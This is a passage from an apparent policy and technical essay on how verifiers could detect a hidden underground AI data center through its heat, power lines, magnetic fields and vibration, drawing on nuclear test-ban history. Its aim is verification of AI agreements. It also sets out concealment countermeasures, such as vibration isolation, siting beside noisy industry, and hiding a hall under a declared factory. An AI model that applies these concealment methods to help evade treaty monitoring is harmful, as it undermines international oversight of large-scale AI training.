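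*Enhanced Coalbed Methane Extraction by Geothermal Stimulation in Deep Coal Mines* (2021) lists a much bigger scheme at the Xiaozhuang mine in China, with 22 MW from 210 litres of water a second. The water alone could hardly supply that much, because it would have to cool by 25 °C and starts at only 21 to 24 °C. Electricity used by the heat pumps probably makes up part of the 22 MW.

The University of Edinburgh wants to cool its supercomputers with water from flooded mine workings nearby, and Modern Power Systems' *Cooling supercomputers* describes a prototype design for up to 9 MW. The mine water would reach 40 °C at most, STV News reports, and natural groundwater flow would carry it to places where heat pumps could use it to warm homes. EPCC's *Waste supercomputer heat and old mines could warm homes* (2024) put the computing facility's heat output at up to 70 GWh a year, an average of 8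 MW, and projected a rise to 272 GWh. That would average 31 MW, more than three times the prototype's maximum.

Old mines can store a lot of heat, but a data center would use up that capacity quickly. Monaghan and colleagues cite an estimate that all the flooded mines in the UK could store about 16 TWh if they warmed by 5 °C. The example site would produce that much heat in 18 years. It would warm a single closed coal mine of 600,000 cubic metres, the Chinese average given earlier, by 20 °C in six days if none of the heat escaped. The surrounding rock would absorb some of the heat and groundwater would carry some away, so the mine would take longer to warm, but nobody has measured how much longer at this scale.

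No measured scheme comes close to 100 MW, which would require 17 times Gateshead's highest flow. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents of the newest hardware might need only 35 MW, or six times that flow, and a large, well-connected coalfield might cope with that. A thermometer in the right borehole could still detect the heat. Monaghan and colleagues report that when researchers injected warm water at a test site in Glasgow, the temperature of the rock and workings around the injection borehole changed rapidly.

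Heat that returns to the surface may take years to do so. In the limestone that Kim and colleagues use as an example, water travels about 0.7 kilometres a year and heat moves three to five times more slowly, so a spring a kilometre away would start to warm after roughly four to seven years. Kim and colleagues suggest comparing many springs and wells, because warming that doesn't follow the weather would stand out more clearly than in a single reading.

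### Warm water in rivers, lakes and the sea

A warm outlet has already helped analysts tell whether a secretive state was running a reactor. *North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Facility* (Liu and Bermudez, 2017) concludes from a plume of water seen at the cooling outlet of a small plutonium reactor in January 2017 that the reactor was very likely operating. That reactor produces about 20 MW of heat at full power, a fifth of the example site's output, but the analysts already knew where the outlet was.

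The temperature rise depends mostly on the river's flow. Once fully mixed, 100 MW of waste heat warms a river flowing at 10 cubic metres a second by 2.4 °C and one flowing at 100 cubic metres a second by 0.24 °C. Thermometers upstream and downstream of a suspected outlet could detect even the smaller rise, because natural variation affects both readings in much the same way. A neighbouring state could take these measurements without permission only if the river crossed the border soon after the outlet.

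Waste heat is easier to hide at sea. Teague and colleagues note that the surface temperature naturally varies by about 0.3 to 0.5 °C even in the steadier ocean basins, so a smaller change would not stand out. They considered a 200 MW cluster on the seabed whose heat spreads over a strip 100 metres wide and mixes through the top 10 metres of water. A current of 0.17 metres a second would keep the warming below 0.3 °C, and most coastal currents are faster. A 100 MW cluster would need only half that current. In nearly still water, their figures imply that 100 MW would warm the surface by about 0.5 to 1.6 °C, which should be detectable.

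An underground site on land would probably discharge through a pipe, not across hectares of seabed. Water that leaves the pipe 10 °C warmer than the sea has to mix with more than 30 times its volume of seawater before the difference falls to 0.3 °C. The warm patch near the outlet is therefore small but distinct, unless the pipe ends in deep water. Lefdal's fjord system works this way, and Welt der Wunder describes its outgoing water as slightly heated.

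Satellites can miss small warm patches because each pixel records an average temperature. Kim and colleagues put the detection limit for thermal satellites at 0.2 to 1 °C, averaged over a pixel 60 to 120 metres wide. In one of Landsat-8's 100-metre pixels, a patch 10 metres square and 10 °C warmer than its surroundings would raise the average by 0.1 °C. A patch 50 metres square and 4 °C warmer would raise it by 1 °C. Teague and colleagues cite a case in which satellites traced warm water from South Korea's Younggwang nuclear plant for up to 100 kilometres, but a plant that size (5,900 MW) releases more than a hundred times as much heat as the example site.

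Newer thermal satellites are much sharper. HotSat-2 has a resolution of 3.5 metres, so the 10-metre patch would cover about eight pixels. Teague and colleagues doubt that this helps with underwater data centers, because the satellite's infrared band is unsuitable for measuring true sea temperature. This matters less for a pipe at the shore, where a verifier needs only the contrast between the outlet and the water beside it, though cloud would still block the view.

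### Steam, warm roofs and melted snow

The closest precedent for spotting a large electrical load by its heat is the gaseous-diffusion plant, an older type of uranium enrichment plant. These plants used huge amounts of electricity and, like data centers, turned almost all of it into heat. Zhang and von Hippel (2000), in *Using commercial imaging satellites to detect the operation of plutonium-production reactors*, showed that the warm roofs of operating plants were visible even in the coarse thermal images of the time. Images with one-metre pixels could show vapour from large cooling towers. *Using Commercial Observation Satellites to Verify that Uranium Enrichment Gaseous Diffusion Plants are Not Operating* limits the conclusion to plants without "significant concealment efforts". An underground site has no warm roof, so only its cooling towers and outlets could be detected this way.

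Analysts still rely on steam to judge whether a plant is operating. Kobayashi (2026), in *Satellite Image Analysis*, inferred from periodic steam emissions since January that a new Chinese plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel had probably started work. The steam came from equipment next to the plant and would have been much weaker evidence if analysts had not already known what the building was for.

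Warm exhaust from a shaft is hard to see on a hot day. In cold weather, its moisture condenses into a visible plume, as it once did outside Pionen. Snow makes even small heat losses visible. If the snow were 30 centimetres deep, fairly fresh and already close to melting, 1% of the example site's heat could clear more than 4,000 square metres a day.

Snow could also expose a buried hot-water pipe that an infrared satellite misses. Kim and colleagues estimate that 3 to 4 metres of limestone over a source at 90 °C keeps the surface within 0.2 °C of the air temperature on a clear night. The right comparison is with nearby bare ground, which normally cools below the air temperature on such nights, so their estimate probably makes the pipe look easier to hide than it is. Their calculation also implies that about 85 watts of heat rise through each square metre of ground, enough to melt roughly 10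 centimetres of light snow a day.

### Cooling with warm water

Many liquid-cooled AI chips can run on water supplied at about 45 °C. Older data centers use much colder water and often need chillers, which work like large refrigerators. Water at 45 °C is warmer than the outside air almost everywhere, so fans blowing air over coils can cool it without a chiller or evaporation. This avoids the noise and electricity use of the chillers' compressors. A typical chiller uses about 1 MW of electricity to remove 5 MW of heat, so a site with 100 MW of servers might save 20 MW.

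Dry coolers must remove the same amount of heat from the servers. If they warm outside air by 15 °C, they need about 5,500 cubic metres of it a second. Kim and colleagues describe such dry cooling at power plants as conspicuous both in size and in infrared. At a data center, the equipment would fill a large yard. It would not produce steam, which is one sign analysts look for, but its rows of fans would be in the open.

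If a site releases its heat into a river or the sea, it needs less water when its coolant is warmer. If the water leaves 30 °C warmer than it entered, instead of 10 °C, the site needs 0.8 cubic metres a second instead of 2.4. The outlet is then smaller but hotter, and the water still warms the river by the same amount once it has mixed.

Warm water is also easier to reuse for heating. EPCC says heat from the Edinburgh facility could warm at least 5,000 households. If that figure refers to the full 70 GWh a year, the example site's heat could warm more than 60,000. Few operators hiding a site could supply that many homes without leaving evidence such as contracts, meters and wide pipes under the streets. The homes would also need little heat in summer, so the site would still need another way to get rid of it.

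### Bringing in 100 MW

Power usually comes from the grid over a high-voltage line. At 132 kV, delivering 100 MW takes about 440 amperes in each of three conductors. An overhead line has pylons visible in satellite images and usually ends at a substation, although Lefdal's operator has put its transformers inside the mountain. Happer and colleagues rated power-line monitoring "promising" and put its range at about 100 metres. It can reveal the voltage as well as the current.

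Burying the cable hides the pylons much better than it hides the current. The magnetic field of a three-phase line is about

B ≈ 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ × I × s / r² tesla

where I is the current, s the spacing between the conductors and r the distance. For conductors 4 metres apart on pylons, this gives 60 nanotesla at 100 metres. Buried cables can lie much closer together, so their fields cancel more completely. At a spacing of 20 centimetres, the field is 3 nanotesla at 100 metres and 30 picotesla at a kilometre, ignoring any shielding by the cable's metal sheath. Even the field at a kilometre is far above the noise of the airborne sensor described earlier, so interference from other power lines is the main limit.

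The trench for a buried cable is visible while it is open and often for some time afterwards. An undersea cable avoids this, and Teague and colleagues point out that such cables already carry gigawatts. But only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables of any kind, and perhaps 20 to 30 can handle large power cables, which is few enough that a verifier could track them.

Electricity records are an alternative to sensors. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that data centers draw a high, flat load, while demand from most commercial buildings varies during the day. However, some factories have equally flat loads, and the utility has to cooperate, which is a problem if it is controlled by the government hiding the site. National totals are too coarse to help, because the example site would use 0.88 TWh a year, about 0.6% of what Norway generates, and grids routinely lose several times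 that share in transmission.

A site could generate its own power, but generators produce waste heat too. The table uses assumed efficiencies of 40% for gas and diesel and 33% for nuclear power.

| Source of 100 MW | Total heat to remove | What a verifier could look for |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 100 MW | Power line or cable trench, substation, magnetic field |
| Gas | 250 MW | Pipeline, hot exhaust, 1,200 tonnes of CO₂ a day |
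| Diesel | 250 MW | About 20 road tankers a day, hot exhaust |
| Nuclear | 300 MW | Large cooling system, fuel deliveries, security |

Generating power on site from gas removes the need for a power line but requires a pipeline. Most of the extra heat leaves through an exhaust at several hundred degrees, which an infrared camera can detect much more easily than lukewarm water. Diesel is practical as a backup, but a year's supply would take more than 7,000 tanker loads.

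Nuclear power needs few deliveries, and reactors of a suitable size already exist. Scher and Thiergart point out that the United States has at least 100 naval reactors with electrical outputs from tens to low hundreds of megawatts. They consider a covert supply of hundreds of megawatts difficult but feasible for a state. Himmelstein (2025) reports in *The nuclear reactor beneath your feet* that the company Deep Fission plans to lower 15 MW reactors into boreholes a mile deep, and that ten would supply 150 MW.

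Depth would hide the reactor itself, but the site would have to get rid of three times as much heat. An undeclared reactor would also breach most countries' nuclear safeguards agreements, giving the concealer a second violation to hide. Reactors emit antineutrinos, particles that pass through any amount of rock, though a practical detector would have to be close by.

### From the mountain to the portals

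A verifier who follows the power and heat has far less to search than one who surveys the rock. The hall could be anywhere within several square kilometres, but a grid-powered, water-cooled site needs a cable, an intake, an outlet and at least one entrance for people and equipment. For most hillsides, only a few places could plausibly receive 100 MW of power, and only a few bodies of water could absorb that much heat. A smaller site leaves more places to check, because a 5 MW supply or outlet is much easier to overlook.

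Instruments that work poorly through rock also become useful at portals. Happer and colleagues expect vents, transformers, power lines and exposed water pipes to vibrate at around a micrometre per second, which is 50 dB above a geophone's noise. A laser vibrometer is 30 to 60 dB noisier than a geophone, so in good air it could pick up such a vent immediately. In the worst conditions, the vent's tone would be about 10 dB below the vibrometer's noise, and 100 seconds of averaging would bring it to 10 dB above.

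Finding a portal doesn't show what it serves. Happer and colleagues consider an exhaust fan's tone "of little value in itself" and more useful for locating the ducts and tunnels behind it. A long pipe or tunnel could also put the outlet kilometres from the hall. *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (2016) is pessimistic about relying on emissions of any kind over the long term, because countermeasures can weaken them. At the example site, they can dilute the heat or move it elsewhere, but 100 MW still has to leave. A verifier who measured 100 MW going into a hillside and 100 MW coming out would have good grounds to ask for an inspection, even without knowing where the hall was.

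## How far the countermeasures work together, and how verifiers can respond

A hundred geophones in a quiet valley would detect the one-milliwatt machine from the earlier examples despite both depth and vibration isolation. Next to heavy industry, the same two measures would hide the machine by a wide margin, unless the verifier could drill or wait for the nearby industry to shut down. Most of the verifier's options therefore depend on how close to the site the host state allows sensors to be placed.

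### One budget in decibels

Gains and losses in decibels add, so one table can show the combined effect of the countermeasures and the verifiers' responses. The table starts with a machine bolted to the rock and shaking at 50 Hz, and a geophone 100 metres away that records for one second. The background is −50 dB in the quiet valley, where it is the geophone's own noise, and −10 dB beside heavy industry. The last two columns give the signal-to-noise ratio after each step.

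| Step | Change | Quiet valley | Beside heavy industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geophone at 100 m, one-second recording | – | +27 dB | −13 dB |
| Ten times the distance: spreading | −20 dB | +7 dB | −33 dB |
| Ten times the distance: absorption | −8 dB | −1 dB | −41 dB |
| One stage of spring mounts | −28 dB | −29 dB | −69 dB |
| Recording for 1,000 seconds | +30 dB | +1 dB | −39 dB |
| Array of 100 sensors | +20 dB | +21 dB | −19 dB |

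How much the verifier needs depends on how many frequencies there are to check. In any one band, the chance that random noise exceeds T times its average power is e^(−T). Between 10 and 250 Hz there are 240,000 bands of 0.001 Hz, so keeping the chance of a false alarm below 1% requires

240,000 × e^(−T) < 0.01

which gives a T of 17, or about 12 dB. The verifier in the quiet valley has 9 dB to spare. The one beside heavy industry is 31 dB short.

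Noise from neighbouring industry lowers the verifier's signal-to-noise ratio by 40 dB, more than either the springs or the extra distance does. It is also the factor that a concealer is least likely to control. If a power cut silenced the neighbouring sites for 17 minutes, the verifier could make a full recording under quiet-valley conditions.

Some of the assumptions favour the verifier, namely that the tone stays within a thousandth of a hertz and that the noise at each of the hundred sensors is unrelated to the noise at the others. If the tone drifts across 0.1 Hz, the verifier loses 10 dB, which would use up the margin in the quiet valley. If a factory shakes all the sensors at once, the array may gain only 10 dB instead of 20, and the verifier beside heavy industry would be 41 dB short instead of 31.

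Other assumptions favour the concealer. The mounts have to work perfectly on every machine for years, and the neighbours have to make noise day and night. The table also counts only one machine, while a 100 MW site would have dozens of transformers humming at exactly the same frequency. Teague and colleagues added 19 to 20 dB to their underwater estimate because the hum of 75 to 100 pods would add up.

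A second stage of springs would help less than the first. Pipes and cables that bypass the springs could cap the total reduction at 40 dB, which would leave +9 dB in the quiet valley. That is slightly too little for the verifier to detect the data center, but combining a month of 1,000-second recordings would add about 17 dB.

The milliwatt figure is still the least certain number. If the true value were a hundred times larger or smaller, every entry would shift by 20 dB. A 20 dB spread makes a large difference to detection range. In their seabed budget, Teague and colleagues estimate that the source is 52 to 72 dB above the level needed for detection, which gives a nominal range of 3 to 60 kilometres in shallow water. They narrow this to a working figure of 5 to 20 kilometres. For underground sites, Koopmanschap and Barten say only that vibration damping "could defeat the signal". By the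 budget above, one stage of damping would not be enough in a quiet valley.

### Where the countermeasures conflict

No single site offers a concealer every countermeasure in the table. Deep rock far from people is usually quiet, so a remote site lacks the 40 dB of industrial noise. It also needs a new power line. Generating the power on site avoids the line, but burning gas or diesel there means removing two and a half times as much heat.

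An industrial area supplies noise, power and an ordinary reason for lorries to arrive, but it also brings witnesses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that building underground, or inside what looks like another kind of facility, would probably require more accomplices than building openly. Teague and colleagues stress instead that deliveries and workers attract no attention at an ordinary industrial building, and they consider such a disguise even easier than going underground. The same site could therefore attract less notice from passers-by even though more insiders knew about it.

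| Type of site | What it helps to hide | What a verifier can still look for |
|---|---|---|
| New hall under a remote mountain | Activity that neighbours would notice | Spoil, new power line, tones against a quiet background |
| Closed mine | Spoil, the void's gravity | An entry in the mine records, any steady tone at all |
| Working mine | Spoil, gravity, vibration, deliveries | Miners, suppliers and safety inspectors who talk |
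| New hall under a declared factory | Vibration, heat, power use, deliveries | Factory staff, spoil, a change in gravity |

Hiding a data center in a working mine leaves the fewest physical weaknesses but depends most on people keeping quiet. Springs aren't in the table because a concealer could install them anywhere. They affect only vibration, so they don't weaken the other evidence.

### Combining weak methods

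If several methods work independently and each finds a hidden site with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is

P = 1 − Π(1 − p)

where Π means multiplying the chances of a miss together. Suppose satellite images have a 30% chance of finding a site, electricity records 40%, a temperature survey of the rivers 20%, and an informant 30%. The chance that all four miss is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 24%, so together they succeed 76% of the time. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, do the same sum from the violator's side: someone with a 20% chance of evading one mechanism and a 5% chance of evading another has a 1% chance of evading both.

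The formula fails when one countermeasure defeats several methods at once. If the data center is under a declared smelter, verifiers can attribute the cooling equipment, the electricity use and the warm water to the smelter. If each of those three methods then has only a 5% chance of detecting the data center, the combined chance falls from 76% to 40%, and the informant alone would give 30%. Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and electricity records as independent because a building that looks normal may still draw an abnormal amount of power. That is true of a warehouse, but high power use is normal for a smelter.

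A verifier should plan for the lower figure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that a rational violator picks the route with the smallest chance of being caught, so a verification system is roughly as strong as its weakest part. Averaging over all possible sites would make the system look better than it is.

Verifiers can place geophones near a site only once they suspect it, so the chance of detection is the chance that the search finds the site multiplied by the chance that the sensors then confirm it. If the search has a 40% chance of success and the sensors confirm 90% of real cases, verifiers catch 36%. Perfect sensors would raise that to only 40%. Keeping the same sensors but adding a second informant, independent of the first and also with a 30% chance of revealing the site, would raise it from 36% to 52%.

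Sensors near a site are more valuable for clearing innocent sites. If each of the four search methods wrongly flags 2% of innocent sites, and the verifier follows up every flag, about 78 of every thousand innocent sites need a closer look. Vibration sensors that wrongly flagged only one in twenty of those would leave about four still under suspicion.

### What each level of access allows

A verifier can use satellites to watch for digging, power lines and cooling equipment without anyone's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten contrast this with aircraft, which need access to airspace, and electricity records, which require a utility's cooperation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) adds customs data on key components as another source of evidence. It also suggests a promise not to interfere with remote sensing, like the one in the US–Russian START agreements. Under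 such a promise, hiding a spoil heap from satellites could itself be a breach, whatever lay underground.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) notes that under some treaties the United States and the Soviet Union tracked each other's deployed weapons with satellites and presumably spies, without inspections. But those weapons were missiles and bombers, which are much harder than a data center to put under a mountain and keep usable.

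Sensors near the border help very little in detecting vibration. The table gives the signal-to-noise ratio for the spring-mounted machine after 1,000 seconds, at three distances from the hall.

| Sensors | Quiet area | Beside heavy industry |
|---|---|---|
| 100 geophones, 10 km away | −77 dB | −117 dB |
| 100 geophones, 1 km away | +21 dB | −19 dB |
| One borehole sensor, 100 m away | +29 dB | +9 to +19 dB |

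Rock absorbs 86 dB more of the signal over 10 kilometres than over 100 metres. A slow machine could be an exception, because at 10 Hz the rock absorbs far less and 5 Hz springs remove only about 10 dB. The same calculation then gives +11 dB in a quiet area. Otherwise, verifiers can use the border to listen for blasting and to measure the temperature of rivers that flow across it. Distance is also a problem at sea. The detection range of 5 to 20 kilometres that Teague and colleagues calculate is less than the 22-kilometre width of a state's territorial waters, so a verifier would have to put hydrophones inside them.

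Near a suspected site, the host's permission matters more than the number of sensors. A verifier with permission can record for months, including nights and holidays, and can measure the power and heat that pass through the portals. Without permission, someone has to plant the sensors and collect the data secretly, which is hard to do with an array of a hundred.

A single borehole sensor 100 metres from the hall would do much better than a hundred geophones on the surface a kilometre away. It would regain the 28 dB lost to distance and, beside heavy industry, also avoid 20 to 30 dB of surface noise. These gains depend on the verifier knowing roughly where the hall is. They also depend on the noise coming from the surface, so the gain would be much smaller in a working mine.

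Verifiers can identify the chips only by entering the site. The experience of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, shows how important it is that inspectors can also visit undeclared sites. According to Baker, the agency's earlier system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite the inspections. The agency now receives tips from national intelligence services and visits sites to check them. It does this far more often in countries that have signed an additional agreement, which makes such visits politically easier.

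The IAEA inspects facilities during construction to check for hidden rooms or piping. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes the same for declared data centers. Extending these inspections to all large underground works would also cover a data hall hidden under a declared factory, but inspectors would have to visit many tunnels that have nothing to do with data centers.

Verifiers also need to gain access quickly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* defines large-scale computing as thousands of chips running for several months. A dispute over entry as long as the one over Kumchang-ri could outlast a training run.

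### What a refusal of access proves

An agreement can make refusal to cooperate a violation in its own right. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that nuclear inspectors may presume a serious breach when a state refuses to cooperate, and that an AI agreement could define refusal as a procedural breach. This gives the other parties grounds to act, but they still don't know what the underground site contains.

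States also refuse inspections for other reasons. Harack and colleagues give the example of Saddam Hussein, who obstructed UN inspectors because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security apparatus to attack his regime. After the 2003 invasion, American search teams found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Similarly, a government might refuse inspectors entry to a mountain because it contains a command bunker.

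How much a refusal proves depends on how often innocent states refuse:

odds after a refusal = odds before × (chance that a violator refuses / chance that an innocent state refuses)

In the earlier example of false alarms, a site had a 9% chance of being a hidden data center. If violators refuse 90% of the time and innocent states refuse 30% of the time, a refusal raises that probability to 23%. If innocent states refuse only 5% of the time, it rises to 64%.

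The parties can influence that second rate before any dispute begins by limiting what inspectors see and record, so that an innocent state has less to lose. Harack and colleagues also advise states to keep AI hardware away from sensitive sites, which would leave fewer places where secrecy has an innocent explanation. Teague and colleagues suggest that a state would arouse suspicion during negotiations if it rejected a clause on seabed hydrophones or regular underwater surveys.

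Even a government that consents to verification can show only that particular hillsides are empty, not that all of them are. Harack and colleagues describe this as an unequal burden of proof, since it is usually much easier to show that something exists than that it doesn't.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists several responses short of an accusation: requests for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of computing clusters, and partial penalties. A standing commission of experts from both sides could handle the early steps. The shutdown is poorly suited to hidden data centers, because it stops the declared clusters while a hidden one keeps running.

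### Counting chips and people instead

Most AI verification researchers would rather not rely on searching for buildings. Scher and Thiergart list geophysical methods for detecting underground construction, but warn that these may not distinguish a data center from anything else underground. They prefer to track chips. They argue that a state that already has chips can probably hide them in clusters of 5,000, while fewer than 20 plants worldwide make the chips. Tracking chips also avoids inspecting the many data centers that do no AI work, some of which run classified government networks. Scher and Thiergart still recommend monitoring data center construction as a backup.

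Tracking chips from the factory misses those that left before the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten think a search for these chips is needed mainly when an agreement starts, and that this search is the task most likely to fail as the computing needed for a violation shrinks. They conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They give no size at which geophysical sensing stops working, and they call the effect of active concealment very uncertain. Even so, they don't want research to concentrate on detection, because progress may be easier on the other tasks.

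Teague and colleagues consider the seabed a worse hiding place than underground or disguised industrial sites, mainly because technicians cannot easily reach hardware under water. They add that sites on land may be easier to detect once running, while underwater ones are harder to build unnoticed.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* departs furthest from geophysical detection. It proposes six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors such as power meters inside data centers, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. It treats satellite images and inspections of suspect sites only as supplements, because a well-hidden site could defeat them and training can be spread over many small clusters. The three technical layers still need substantial research, so the three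 that depend on people would be available first.

The formula for combining detection methods also applies to leaks by staff. Lefdal's commercial chief budgets for 170 staff at a 100 MW site. If each had a 0.5% chance per year of revealing the secret, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 57%. With 20 staff, it would be 10%. A concealer who vets and watches everyone could lower both figures, but this would affect all staff at once, so their chances of leaking would again not be independent. Automation would also reduce the number of people who know the secret. The published contributor lists for GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini have 287, 529 and 1,254 names, but a secret project could need far fewer people if AI did more of the engineering.

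Counting chips also makes a physical search easier. If tracing reduced the unexplained stock to 100,000 H100-equivalents, the largest possible hidden site would draw between 35 and 130 MW, depending on the hardware. A verifier looking for a single large site could then ignore every mine and hillside that couldn't get that much power.

### Three inspections or seven

Negotiators faced similar residual doubt in the talks on banning nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States and the Soviet Union argued over how many suspicious events inspectors could visit each year. According to a chronology in Time, the Soviet Union offered three inspections in August 1960 and the United States wanted 20. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in November 1961, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies".

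Nikita Khrushchev reopened the question of on-site inspections in a letter to President Kennedy on 19 December 1962, but would accept two or three at most, according to the Arms Control Association. By February 1963 the Americans had lowered their demand to seven, which The Harvard Crimson linked to advances in detection. The gap had narrowed from 17 inspections to four, but the two sides still failed to agree on a number.

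Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers reflected political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not seismic measurements. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records disagreement over the number even inside the Kennedy administration. The treaty signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where tests were the only ones that needed inspections.

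The difference between three and seven inspections a year mattered. Suppose 20 events a year looked suspicious and inspectors chose among them at random. Each secret test would have a 15% chance of being inspected under the Soviet offer and a 35% chance under the American one. Over four secret tests, the chance that at least one would be inspected would be 48% and 82% respectively. Scientists could calculate these probabilities, but they could not determine scientifically which was high enough.

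Twenty years later, specialists still disagreed about whether a test ban could be verified. Sykes and Evernden (1982), in *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, argued that seismic networks could monitor a total ban even if a state took extreme measures to evade them. *Seismic verification of underground explosions* called a verifiable total ban "a contradiction in terms", because no technology could rule out very small tests. *Seismic verification of a comprehensive test ban*, an article from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, took a middle position, arguing that even extensive networks inside the country would miss some explosions and that each nation would have to decide what risk it could accept.

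Daley describes how both sides of the test ban debate used decoupling in their arguments. Opponents assumed ideal geology and faultless construction, and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as disqualifying. Supporters emphasised how hard the evasion would be and what would happen to a state that was caught. In a debate over an AI agreement, an opponent could likewise quote the −19 dB figure for a site beside heavy industry, and a supporter could quote the +21 dB figure for the quiet valley from the same table.

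An inspection quota would work differently for data centers because they stay in place. In the earlier example of 22 flagged sites, seven inspections a year would cover every site in just over three years, and three a year would take more than seven years. But a model can finish training within months, and Daley warns that a regime that detects a training run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. The quota for AI would have to be larger, or the list of suspect sites much shorter.

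The Soviet worry about spying would apply here too, because a geophone outside a suspected data center also records vehicles, drilling and anything else that shakes the mountain. Daley describes a loop in which fear of espionage restricts access, restricted access leaves doubt, and doubt leads the other side to demand more access. Daley's main remedy is to build monitoring systems that separate evidence of compliance from secrets and let the inspected state check what they collected. Geophone systems could pass on only agreed frequency bands and give both sides the same data.

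Daley also recommends testing the instruments jointly before negotiating positions harden. An international Group of Scientific Experts did this for nuclear tests, spending two decades on methods that the 1996 test-ban treaty later adopted. AI verification would need much shorter cycles. Recording above Pionen or Boyers, as proposed earlier, would make a good first joint test. If the operator ran the pumps first on springs and then with the springs locked, the recordings would show both the source strength and the effect of isolation.
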